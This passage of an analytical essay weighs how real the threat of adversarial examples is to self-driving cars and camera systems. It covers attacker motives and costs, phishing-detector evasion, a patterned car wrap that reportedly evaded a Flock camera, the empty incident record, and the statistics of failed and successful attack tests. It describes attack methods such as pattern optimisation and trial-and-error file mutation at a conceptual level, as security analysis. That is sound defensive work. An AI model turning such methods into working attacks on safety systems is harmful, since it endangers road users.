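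The proof also covers only one image and one classifier. As a car approaches a sign, each frame is a new image with its own radius, and turning the sign a few degrees can change thousands of pixels. The guarantee does not cover the detector that finds the sign, the tracker, the planner or the brakes.

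## Whether real attackers would use adversarial examples

A defence against adversarial examples costs money and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so its value depends on whether anyone will attack. Many sceptics accept that adversarial examples work but doubt that a real attacker would choose them when there are easier ways to make a car fail.

### Cheaper ways to defeat a stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues imagined someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. Designing adversarial stickers for a road sign takes effort and expertise, and the stickers may not transfer to the car's model. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have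 to plan for missing signs anyway.

This argument rested on a photograph of a fallen sign and common sense, not data on what attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues also wrote that knocking over the sign would be 100% successful, but that claim covers only the car's sign detector. A car that has the sign on a stored map may still stop. The map would also help against stickers, so it does not make stickers the better choice for an attacker.

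The paper applies the same reasoning to other proposed attacks. An intruder who has to pass both a face recognition system and a guard would prefer a good mask, which fools both, to patterned glasses that fool only the software. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines would prefer fake mud or a spray that spoils the photograph, because a person may check what the camera recorded. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to alter anything and can present ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which the paper calls the "test set attack".

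The rarity of attacks affects whether a defence is worthwhile. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a comparison in which one defended model beat an undefended one only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. In general, if a defence loses *a* percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains *b* points on attacked ones, it reduces the number of errors only when

share of inputs attacked > a / (a + b)

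Bunzel found that robust models lost an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet. If the gain under attack were 60 points, the threshold would be about 12%, and attackers surely alter far fewer road signs than that. But the formula treats all errors as equally harmful, while an attacker chooses the most harmful ones. If an error caused by an attack were a thousand times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold would fall to about one input in 7,000.

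### What attackers do online

Attackers try to fool machine-learning systems on the internet every day, so their behaviour there is some guide to what they might do elsewhere. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied a cybersecurity company's detector for phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing samples, which experts then had to review by hand. Most looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques known for decades.

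Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers often judge how hard an attack is by counting queries, but a criminal may care more about the hours of work. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured the human effort.

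A third case is Facebook's spam filter, which combines machine learning with other checks in several layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as repeated queries. A spammer has to get past every layer, so fooling one neural network achieves little. Fooling a car's detector for one frame has similarly little effect.

This is better evidence than a thought experiment, but the phishing sample was drawn from pages that made the detector uncertain. A well-optimised page could have made the detector confidently wrong, and would then never have been queued for review. Apruzzese and colleagues were careful about their title's claim, concluding in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, citing Apruzzese and colleagues without a new search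 for attackers.

The title is also about gradients, which attackers don't need. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep whichever work best, and repeat. The resulting file would still be an adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues define the term broadly enough to include a misspelled word that gets an email past a spam filter. Real attackers therefore do use adversarial examples, mostly crude ones. It is still unclear whether anyone would go to the trouble of designing a pattern to fool a car.

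### When a subtle attack is worth the trouble

The four main replies to the sceptics are that an altered sign may pass inspection, affect only machines, be cheap to copy, and be hard to trace. How much each matters depends on what the attacker wants.

An adversarial sign that doesn't arouse suspicion gives the attacker more time. Drivers will probably report a missing stop sign within days, but a sign with what looks like graffiti may stay up for months. The extra time matters little to someone who wants one crash tonight, but it matters more if the attack works only occasionally or the target is a particular car that may not pass for weeks.

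An attacker who wants to discredit one manufacturer would have reason to put an adversarial pattern on a stop sign rather than knock it over, which would endanger every driver. The pattern may affect only automated cars, so other traffic would keep stopping and the car that failed to stop would appear to be at fault.

Being able to copy a design gives attackers only a limited advantage. One design may work on every car with the same software, which saves design work, but somebody still has to put up each sign, and that takes about as long as covering a sign with a bag. Digital advertising is an exception, since one hacked video could appear on many screens. The Ben-Gurion researchers stopped a Tesla with a stop sign that appeared in an advertisement for half a second.

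Investigators may blame a crash on an ordinary software error if nobody examines the sign. But a sticker remains at the scene as evidence, and the car's cameras may have recorded it. A projected image leaves no evidence except in those recordings.

A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. Let G be the value of success to the attacker, p the chance of success, c the cost, q the chance of being caught and L the penalty. Then

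expected payoff = p·G − c − q·L

Take a success worth 100 units and these invented figures:

| | Covering the sign | Altering the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 50% |
| Cost | 1 | 20 |
| Chance of being caught | 20% | 5% |
| Payoff if the penalty is 200 | 49 | 20 |
| Payoff if the penalty is 500 | −11 | 5 |

With the lower penalty, covering the sign is the better choice. Reusing the altered sign's design at ten junctions would cut its cost to 2 per sign and raise the payoff to 38, but covering the sign would still pay more. With the higher penalty, only altering the sign is worth attempting. The sceptics' argument is therefore weaker the more an attacker fears being caught.

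### Vandals, criminals and states

Vandals usually want a quick or visible result, which they can get with paint or a saw. They have little reason to design an adversarial pattern, though some might print one that someone else has published.

Spam and phishing are full of evasion because criminals profit from it. It is harder to profit from making a car miss a stop sign, and a thief who wants to stop a robotaxi doesn't need an adversarial example, since standing in front of it works. Extortion is more plausible, because someone could threaten a manufacturer with a pattern that works on its whole fleet. The threat would be more credible if the attacker had tested the pattern on a real car, which anyone who can buy or rent the same model of car could do.

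States have the money to buy a target vehicle, extract its software and design an attack with full knowledge of the model, and they may value deniability. But a state that can mount such an attack may also be able to hack the car directly, as Tencent's researchers did when they steered a Tesla with a gamepad.

Armies at war have their own reasons to fool machine vision. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes Russian military trucks painted with stripes to confuse enemy image recognition. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory explains that a model may not recognise a zebra-striped truck because its training data is unlikely to include one. The stripes are a crude adversarial example, and the announcement gives no evidence of how well they work.

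The truck crews can't disable the enemy's camera, so they have to change how their trucks look. People who want to avoid surveillance are in a similar position. A saboteur at a junction can usually reach the road sign and has easier options than an adversarial example.

### The patterned Toyota and the Flock camera

Flock Safety sells cameras that read licence plates and record each vehicle's make, colour, dents and stickers. Hindustan Times' *Flock Cameras Are Spreading Across America* reports that the company has 120,000 cameras in the United States, which capture 20 billion plates a month, too many for people to look at most of the images. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued that drivers would prefer fake mud to an adversarial plate, but they had in mind traffic cameras whose photographs a person might review. If Flock's software misses a car, it may never come to anyone's attention.

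Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity researcher, started a project called noRecognition after feeling uneasy about being tracked at a protest. *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the system generates a pattern, tests it on detection software, and adjusts it if the software still detects the object. In *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026), Swearingen said the project had run 31.7 million digital tests and used AI throughout. Each model tested had failed against at least one pattern, but no single pattern yet worked against many models.

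On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen unveiled the project and reported a test in which a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a patterned vinyl wrap drove past a live Flock camera. The camera filmed the car, but its software logged nothing. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, but said the wheels had been a problem. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* called the result encouraging but stressed that it was a single test. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* added that no one had independently audited the result and that Swearingen had not published the raw logs.

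In September, the YouTube channel Donut Media, which had helped wrap the car, gave a fuller account of the tests. According to Carscoops (2026), the camera classified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. Swearingen said the camera saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car when the bodywork was wrapped, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too.

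Covering the car's windows weakens the August claim considerably, because windows help to identify a car and plain vinyl might have worked just as well. None of the published accounts of the car test mentions a plain wrap. For clothing, the project does test each pattern against a plain black garment of the same size, according to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand summary of the project's research. In simulation, patterned clothing hid people from one commercial camera's detector in 148 of 240 tests.

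Flock does not appear to have replied publicly to the demonstration. The company was barely answering journalists that month, and Mother Jones' *Flock execs are taking credit for catching bad cops now* (2026) quotes an automatic reply saying that the media team was "touching grass". Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, later defended the cameras in a newspaper interview, but he was discussing police misuse.

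The demonstration does count against the claim that nobody outside a university would bother to make adversarial examples. Swearingen had a motive, spent about a year on the work, and raised more than $40,000 from the public after asking for $5,000. According to the hamradio.my summary, the project uses gradients as well as trial and error, so at least one person with a practical aim computes them. The law also gave Swearingen a reason to fool only the software, since covering a licence plate is illegal. The wrap left the plate visible and targeted the software that detects the car.

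Most opponents of Flock cameras have used simpler methods than adversarial examples. People have attacked the cameras with shotguns, saws and spray paint. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes a man in Minnesota who blocks a camera's view with a sign taped to a roof rake.

Success against a Flock camera is also weak evidence of danger on the road. The camera discards detections below a fairly high confidence threshold, and missing one car does its owner little harm. The designers of a braking system have to weigh false alarms against collisions, so they may set the threshold much lower. The system also has many more frames in which to detect the car ahead, and it may have radar or lidar, which can detect a solid object even if the camera can't tell that it is a car. Few drivers would want to hide their car from the vehicle behind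 them, since it might then hit them.

The people most at risk may be those who wear the patterns. A garment designed to hide its wearer from surveillance software could also hide a pedestrian from a car that relies on cameras. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the car often hit people wearing a published pattern of this kind, but they did not test an ordinary T-shirt for comparison. Nobody has published a test of noRecognition clothing on a car. A crash caused by such a garment would be an accident, so the sceptics' argument about attackers' motives would not apply.

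### The incident record

As of late 2026, no adversarial example has been publicly confirmed to have caused a crash or injury by fooling a car or another safety-critical perception system. Researchers carried out the known successful attacks on commercial cars. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They presented that result in February 2023, so it doesn't cover later years.

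The catalogue PromptRiskDB does list an incident, *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, in which adversarial examples were found in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. It resembles the case that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, and may be the same one. The incident concerns passwords rather than physical safety.

The empty record is weak evidence for several reasons:

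- **Few targets.** For most of the period since 2017, few cars on public roads would have driven past a stop sign because their software missed it. In most cars with sign recognition, a human was still driving.
- **Poor detection.** A car that misses a patterned sign behaves like a car that misses an ordinary one. Unless somebody examines the sign, investigators may blame the software or the driver.
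- **Little reporting.** Manufacturers hold the recordings that would reveal an attack and have little reason to publicise one. Incident databases depend largely on what the press reports.

The lack of reported attacks is still some evidence of how often they happen. If one in 20 successful attacks were recognised and reported, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no reports after 20 independent attacks, but only a 0.6% chance after 100. It is therefore quite possible that a handful of attacks have gone unnoticed, but a common method of causing crashes would probably have come to light by now.

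### Traffic cones and ordinary failures

People who wanted to disrupt robotaxis have found easier ways than adversarial examples. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled Waymo and Cruise cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The method needed no knowledge of the software and cost almost nothing. This fits the prediction of Gilmer and colleagues well, at least for attackers who want publicity. But the cones made the cars stop, which is usually the safe response, so the protests show much less about how someone might make a robotaxi hit a person than about how easily someone can take one out of service.

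Visible attacks are also more likely to enter the public record. The protesters wanted people to see the cones, and a cone on a bonnet makes a good photograph. An attacker who altered a sign subtly to avoid suspicion would leave far less to report.

Ordinary failures have so far had larger documented effects than adversarial examples. Cluley reports that police have stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint after Flock's cameras matched plates incorrectly, with no attacker involved. Gilmer and colleagues note that even the best detectors miss some unaltered stop signs, and that self-driving cars must cope with pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them.

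An attacker could learn from such failures. If a shirt with a speed limit sign on it confuses a car, an attacker can buy one online instead of optimising a pattern on a neural network. This is a physical version of the test set attack. Fixing ordinary errors can therefore improve security too, because it leaves fewer failures for an attacker to copy.

Waymo reports that its robotaxis are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its figures include any crashes caused by attacks, so attacks can't have been common and harmful enough to cancel out the cars' advantage. But few people, if any, were trying to fool the cars with adversarial patterns during that period, so the figures would be a poor forecast if attackers became more numerous or more skilled.

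## What a failed attack shows

In several of the cases so far, researchers tried an attack and it did not work. How much such a negative result shows depends on the power of the test, which is the chance that the test would have found a working attack if one existed.

### How far a failure should change someone's mind

Let p be the chance, before the test, that a working attack exists, and let d be the power of the test. A test can fail in two ways. Either a working attack exists and the test missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there was nothing to find, which has probability 1 − p. After a failure, the chance that a working attack exists is therefore

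p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose that 80 out of 100 car models have a weakness that some attack could exploit, so p = 0.8. A weak test that detects 20% of vulnerable models (d = 0.2) exposes 16 of them. Of the 84 models that pass, 64 (76%) are still vulnerable. A strong test with d = 0.9 exposes 72 and lets 28 pass, of which 8 (29%) are vulnerable. Passing the weak test changes the estimate little, whatever its starting value. A sceptic who starts at p = 0.2 would end at 17% after the weak test and 2% after the strong one.

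If an attack had some power to reveal a weakness, its failure lowers the chance that the weakness exists, at least slightly. The formula therefore contradicts the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, taken literally. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website about reasoning, makes the same point and adds that the evidence may be very weak if the cause was unlikely to produce a visible sign.

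In practice, a failed attack is often weak evidence that a system is secure. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that mattered, yet its investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Similarly, if a system had an 80% chance of being vulnerable, a failed attack that had a 5% chance of exposing the vulnerability would lower that figure only to 79%.

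The formula also needs a definition of "working attack". If putting a bag over a stop sign counts, p is close to 1 for any car that relies on its camera, so no test is necessary. Carlini and colleagues warn that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

### What gives a test power

Adapting the attack to the target probably matters most. Wang and colleagues redesigned the published stop sign attacks around their simulated car's braking distance, and attacks that had always failed began to work. The detectors and the car had not changed, so they had missed an existing weakness in their first test. Optimising the false lidar points aimed at Apollo had a similar effect. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptation to be "of very limited utility" because researchers tuned the existing attacks to earlier systems.

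A physical attack also has to suit the conditions in which the camera will see it. The July 2017 test by Lu and colleagues used patterns optimised for one fixed view, so it had little chance of finding the patterns that later worked.

An attack can also fail because the tester made a mistake. Testers can check for this with a positive control, which tests whether the same attack works somewhere. Carlini and colleagues suggest attacking an undefended copy of the system, a defence that others have already broken, or a model built to be vulnerable. Wang and colleagues included such a control in their 2024 tests on four commercial cars, so the failed attacks are some evidence about the cars themselves.

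One part of the 2023 study lacked such a control. The researchers printed a pattern that its inventors had optimised for Faster R-CNN, but tested it on a separately trained copy of that detector. The pattern had an effect only between 40 and 45 metres, and Wang and colleagues suspected that it had transferred poorly. The simulated car's safe stops in that case are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a pattern that fooled its detector.

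Software testing offers a good example of a strong negative result. *The HACMS program* describes Csmith, a tool for testing compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Csmith found 325 bugs in various C compilers, which showed that it could find bugs where they existed. In CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, it found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover. After those errors were fixed, Csmith ran for about six years of processor time and found no case in which CompCert produced wrong code. No published test of a car's resistance to adversarial examples comes close to this combination of effort and control.

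Trying many attacks adds power if they fail for different reasons. Ten independent tests with d = 0.2 have a combined power of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Ten versions of one method may have almost no more power than one version, since whatever stops the first is likely to stop the rest. The 28 failures on commercial cars came from three published methods, none adapted to the cars, so they should count as far fewer than 28 independent tests.

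The attacker's skill and independence also matter. Carlini and colleagues say that researchers who have worked hard on a defence must then try as hard as possible to break it, which is difficult to do with one's own work. Tramèr and colleagues audited 13 defences, nearly all of which had survived adaptive attacks by their own designers, and broke all 13.

The updating formula can be used in reverse to work out from that result how powerful the designers' tests could have been. If the 13 were a random sample of defences that had passed their designers' tests, at least 79% of all such defences would be breakable, at 95% confidence. If the prior chance that a defence was breakable was 80%, the tests had a power of at most about 4%. If the prior was 95%, their power could have been as high as 80%. The audit therefore can't show whether the designers tested badly or whether their tests were decent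 but let too many breakable defences through because almost every defence of the time was breakable. In either case, a designer's report of a failed attack gave little reassurance.

### What three runs can show

The number of runs limits what a failed attack shows. If an attack has a true success rate r, the chance that it fails three times in a row is (1 − r)³. This chance is 5% when r is about 63%, so three failures in three runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an attack that works almost two times in three.

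| Runs, all failures | Highest true success rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

For more than 30 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this shortcut to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications.

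The three-run limit applies to each of the 28 failed combinations in the four-car tests. Three identical failures still leave a wide range of possible success rates, as the table shows. Wang and colleagues were therefore wrong to argue that they could not calculate statistical significance because the results did not vary, and that data which match a hypothesis perfectly need no further test.

Their better argument is that a car has several chances to detect a sign during each approach, and the attack failed every time, so a few more runs were unlikely to change the outcome. This makes a success rate near 63% implausible for most combinations, but it doesn't rule out an attack that works one time in ten.

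Changing light meant the researchers could not do 30 runs for every sign. But their 42 runs took only a little over two hours per car, so they could have done 30 runs of the most promising sign in one afternoon. That would have lowered the limit for one attack from 63% to 10%, though they would have learned nothing about most of the others.

Repeating an attack measures how reliable it is, not whether a better one exists. If a printed sign fails in all 300 runs, its success rate is probably below 1%, but those failures are almost no evidence about a sign with a different pattern. Once a few runs have shown that an attack is unreliable, a tester who wants to know whether a car is vulnerable should usually try new attacks instead.

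The test also covered only four cars, one of which was vulnerable to at least one altered stop sign. If the four were a random sample of models, the share of vulnerable models could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. More drives past each sign with the same four cars would not narrow that range.

An upper limit is also a poor estimate of risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the chance of events that have not yet happened, warns that cautious limits may backfire when used in later decisions. A carmaker that treated the upper limits as the actual risks would rate an attack that failed in all three tests (63%) as more dangerous than one that failed in all ten (26%), only because it had tested the first one less.

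Pretending to know nothing beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because two standard ways of representing ignorance give different average success rates after three failures, 20% and 12.5%. The paper advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means stating what is already known about similar cases and then updating on the new result. For attacks on cars, the known facts include that most published patterns transfer poorly and that attackers who adapted theirs succeeded.

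### The negative results compared

The ratings in the last column are judgements of how well each test could find a better attack of the same general kind, such as another printed pattern on a sign.

| Negative result | Adapted to the target? | Positive control? | Power to find a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed signs and YOLO, July 2017 | To the detector, but for one fixed view | On digital images only | Very low |
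| Stickered signs and two detectors, October 2017 | No | Yes, on a classifier | Very low |
| Designers' tests of 13 defences, before the 2020 audit | Usually, but incompletely | Varied | Too low to reassure, since all 13 later failed |
| Published signs and a simulated car, 2023 | To the detector, not to the whole car | Yes, except for Faster R-CNN | Low |
| 28 of 30 combinations on four cars, 2024 | No | Yes, on research models | Low |
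| Attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers, since 2017 | Yes, by many independent teams | Yes, on other defences | High, but only for small pixel changes |

The October 2017 and 2024 tests rate poorly partly because they were not designed to answer the question in that column. Each had much more power to show whether existing patterns would work on new targets. If each of the 30 combinations in 2024 had independently had a 50% chance of working, close to the average transfer rate in the original papers, the chance of two or fewer successes would have been less than one in two million. The combinations were not independent, but the result is still strong evidence against a rate that high on commercial cars.

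The positive control for the July 2017 test was weaker than it looks. The iterative attack, applied digitally, cut YOLO's detection of the cropped signs to zero, but YOLO had detected only 11% of them before the attack. The sample was also small, so a drop in detection from 28% to 18% had only about a 40% chance of reaching statistical significance.

A negative result can be useful even when the test had low power. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer discusses geologists who have found no early traces of tectonic plate movement. Such old traces might not have survived, so their absence proves little. Brewer argues that treating the absence as evidence is still worthwhile because it leads geologists to investigate their assumptions, such as how well the relevant rocks survive.

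In the four-car study, Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the failed attacks and discovered that the cars store the signs they detect in memory. This finding is more useful to a carmaker than the failures themselves.

### Successful attacks need the same scrutiny

One well-controlled success proves that an attack can work on that system under those conditions, however many other attempts fail. It does not show that the attack is reliable or would work on another car. The two earlier tests of altered signs on commercial cars each consisted of a single try, as Wang and colleagues confirmed with the researchers who ran them. One success in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Even the two signs that worked against Car 2 in all three runs might have a true success rate of only 37%.

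A successful attack also needs a control, because a detector may miss a sign that nobody has altered. In the 2023 measurements, YOLO v2 missed the stickered sign in 71% of frames and an ordinary sign in 66%. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the stickers raise the miss rate this much and an 80% chance that they have no effect. Seeing the detector miss the stickered sign in one frame should raise the first estimate only to 21%. The *ShapeShifter* tests, which placed a real sign beside the altered one, were far more convincing.

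Successful attacks are more likely to be published than failed ones. Tramèr and colleagues note that papers on breaking defences typically present only the final attack that worked, and leave out how the researchers found it and what they tried before. If journals published every success and one failure in ten, an attack that worked in 20 out of 100 attempts would appear in print as 20 successes and 8 failures, a success rate of 71%. Nobody knows how many teams have tried and failed to fool a production car. Papers that propose defences have the opposite bias, towards failed attacks, because a designer who breaks their own defence has nothing to publish.

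In many of the most impressive results, the attacker also had unusual advantages. The redesigned stop signs and the objects that fooled both camera and lidar relied on full knowledge of the models, which an outsider rarely has for a commercial car. Per-frame scores can also overstate how well an attack hides a sign, since a single detection may be enough for a car that stores the signs it has detected.

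The failed and successful attacks therefore conflict less than they seem to. Failed attacks tend to understate what a determined attacker could do, and a typical attacker would usually achieve less than the successful attacks suggest.

### Who should have to prove what

Security engineers usually put the burden of proof on whoever says a system is safe, with good reason, since programs that ran for years without incident have turned out to have serious flaws. Even a proof can leave a gap. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) describes seL4, the core of an operating system, for which researchers had proved that information could flow only as its security policy allowed. Five years later, other researchers discovered Spectre, a processor flaw that let information leak through hardware behaviour the proof had not covered.

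A later version of the paper, *Guarantees in Security* (2024), draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that security claims should develop through counterexamples. On this view, a claim that a car resists printed patterns is a conjecture that stands until someone refutes it, and it earns trust by surviving serious attempts to do so. The 2017 stop sign dispute developed this way, with the Illinois group producing the counterexample to its own earlier claim.

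The engineers' case is stronger when public safety is at risk. Altman and Bland accept that doctors should normally wait for positive evidence before adopting a new treatment, but question whether a lack of evidence justifies inaction when public health is at stake. They describe a heart treatment that cut deaths by 22%, but whose benefit took years to be recognized because only 5 of 24 trials had found a statistically significant effect. A carmaker that waits for a confirmed attack may face a similar problem, because weak tests and poor incident records are unlikely to provide that proof.

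Sceptics can reply that this standard has no stopping point. Like the engineers, Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from the premise that a breach shows a system is insecure, but no observation shows that one is secure. It follows that no evidence could refute the claim that every car without a certain defence is insecure, because refuting it would require showing that a car without the defence is secure.

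Herley argues that this makes security advice work like a ratchet, because a new attack can justify adding a defence to the list but no finding can justify removing one. For example, following the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts could mean memorising 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of π. Each rule protects against something, but nobody can say which to drop when following all of them is impossible.

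A carmaker with a limited budget has the same difficulty. Stickers, lasers, printed commands and ordinary missed signs could all cause a crash, but the carmaker can't rank them just by knowing that each is possible. Adding "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't help because, as Herley notes, nobody can ever establish that the condition was met. If the carmaker chooses the wrong defence, the harm also lasts for as long as the defence is in use. Adversarial training, for example, reduces accuracy.

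Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference. If it makes none under those conditions, the claim fails. Herley's examples suggest that crash records are unlikely to show the difference. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks, and if an attack harms one person in a million each year, a comparison would need millions of people over several years. But researchers can create the conditions themselves by attacking cars with and without the defence on a test track.

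Making each side prove its own claim is probably fairest. A manufacturer that says its cars resist altered signs should show tests with enough power to have found a weakness. It is also best placed to run them, since it has the model, the software and as many cars as it needs. Outsiders' tests have low power largely because manufacturers keep the model and software secret. Someone who says that every car needs a particular defence should name the attacker, the conditions and the result that would prove the claim wrong.

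Suppose a manufacturer tests the claim that a skilled team with three months and a rented car can design a sign that passers-by would not report but that makes the car miss a stop in at least half of 30 approaches at normal speed. If the team succeeds, the manufacturer has a specific weakness to fix and a way to check the repair. If the team fails, and it has broken most comparable systems in the same time, the manufacturer has a reason to spend the money on something else first.

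## How quickly findings go out of date

Even a strong negative result applies only to the version of the car that was tested and the attacks known at the time. A manufacturer whose car survives three months of expert attack still has to decide how long to rely on that result. The negative results on adversarial examples offer limited guidance, because one was overturned in the study that reported it and another has stood for about nine years.

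### How long the negative results lasted

On 12 July 2017, Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could design a pattern that kept working as a car approached. OpenAI answered the question for classifiers five days later, and the Illinois group answered it for detectors after 148 days. Several other results have lasted longer.

| Negative result | What ended it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
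| Changing views defeat patterns made for classifiers (July 2017) | OpenAI's picture of a cat | 5 days |
| Changing views defeat patterns made for detectors (July 2017) | The Illinois group's altered stop sign | 148 days |
| No evidence of a physical pattern that fools a detector (October 2017) | The same stop sign | 59 days |
| Published stop sign attacks don't make a simulated car run the sign (2023) | A redesigned attack in the same study | No time at all |
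| A laser removes few points from a lidar with pulse fingerprinting (2023) | A revised attack by the same group | About 2 years |
| Most published hiding attacks fail on four commercial cars (2024) | Nothing published so far | About 2 years and counting |
| An adversarially trained classifier keeps about 45% accuracy under attack (2017) | Nothing; stronger attacks cut it only to 44% | About 9 years and counting |

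The quick reversals are the best known, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose researchers publish 100 negative results with a half-life of ten years, meaning that later work overturns half of them in that time. After one year, later work will have overturned about seven, on average six months after publication. Someone who had heard only of those seven would think negative results last about six months, when the true average is more than 14 years.

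A result can also survive simply because nobody tries to overturn it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem while building *AutoAdvExBench*, a collection of published defences against adversarial examples. They selected 211 papers that had public code and differed from one another, but could run the defences from only 46. Most of the others relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. They also note that academics rarely regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so few people have a reason to try.

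The four-car result is even harder to challenge. Wang and colleagues agreed not to reveal which car produced which result, so another team can't rent Car 1 and try a better sign on it. In two years, no one has published an attempt to overturn the result. It is much more impressive that the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy has held up through nine years of attacks by many skilled teams.

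### Better attacks, new systems and fixes

Findings go out of date for different reasons, and not all of them affect failed and successful attacks alike.

| What changes | Effect on a failed attack | Effect on a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks improve, but the system stays the same | A better attack may work | None |
| A new system replaces the old one | The new system may be vulnerable | The attack may no longer work |
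| The manufacturer fixes a weakness | The fix may create another weakness | The attack may no longer work |

As long as a car's cameras and software don't change, the same set of signs will fool it. Researchers can discover more of those signs over time, but the ones they have already found will keep working, so the strongest known attack on the car can get stronger but not weaker.

A new version of a system can make findings about both failed and successful attacks out of date. McAfee's tape fooled a 2016 camera system but not the 2020 version, although McAfee tested the newer one only briefly. Some attacks were less successful against Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 than against Alpamayo 1, while others were more successful.

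A successful attack should stop working once the flaw behind it is fixed. Tesla, for example, said it had repaired the main flaw that let Tencent's researchers break into its software. Repairs to a neural network are harder to verify, because a defence may stop the published attack but fail against one adapted to that defence. Retraining can also change how the network responds to images unrelated to the original problem. A carmaker that fixes one weakness should therefore repeat its old tests, including those the car passed.

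Cars are the most vulnerable to improving attacks because they often stay on the road for well over a decade. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once. A carmaker can update only cars that can receive new software, and a more robust model may need more computing power than an old car has. Tesla told McAfee that it would not address the tape problem in the affected generation of hardware. If any of those cars still use the original camera software, attackers could draw on a decade of newer research against them.

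Cars also get cheaper as they age, so an attacker can more easily buy one to practise on. Robotaxis should have less of a problem, since one company controls the whole fleet and can update it or take it off the road.

### How confidence falls with time

A simple model can show how much a negative result loses as attacks improve. Suppose a team tries every published attack on a car and none works. Let p be the chance that a working attack nevertheless exists, which the team can estimate with the updating formula for failed tests. If one exists, suppose that researchers have the same chance of finding it in every year that they haven't yet found it. This is a constant-rate model, and it gives

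chance that no working attack is known after t years = 1 − p(1 − e^(−λt))

Here λ (lambda) is the rate of discovery per year and e is about 2.718. The half-life, the time by which researchers have a 50% chance of finding an attack that exists, is about 0.69/λ years.

The table assumes a half-life of two years and uses the two tests from the earlier example, in which 80 of 100 car models were vulnerable. There was still a 76% chance that a working attack existed against a car that passed the weak test, compared with 29% for one that passed the strong test.

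| Years since the test | No known attack, after the weak test | No known attack, after the strong test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 4 | 43% | 79% |
| 10 | 26% | 72% |

No known attack worked in either test, so both looked equally good at first. But the weak test loses its value much faster because it left more weaknesses for others to find. Confidence never falls below 1 − p, the chance that there was no weakness to find.

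These figures are for someone who has not checked for new attacks since the test. If people have kept looking and found nothing, the chance that a working attack exists falls over time. With the same two-year half-life, it would fall from 76% to 44% after four years of searching, and to 9% after ten. If nobody has been looking, it stays at 76% however old the result is. A carmaker therefore needs to know how hard people have tried to break a system, as well as how long ago it passed a test.

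The half-life in this example is invented, and the available evidence is too limited to estimate a reliable one from. A single reversal after 148 days is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a half-life between four weeks and 11 years. The four-car result doesn't help much, because even if researchers had tried to overturn it throughout, two years without success would be compatible with a half-life as short as five and a half months.

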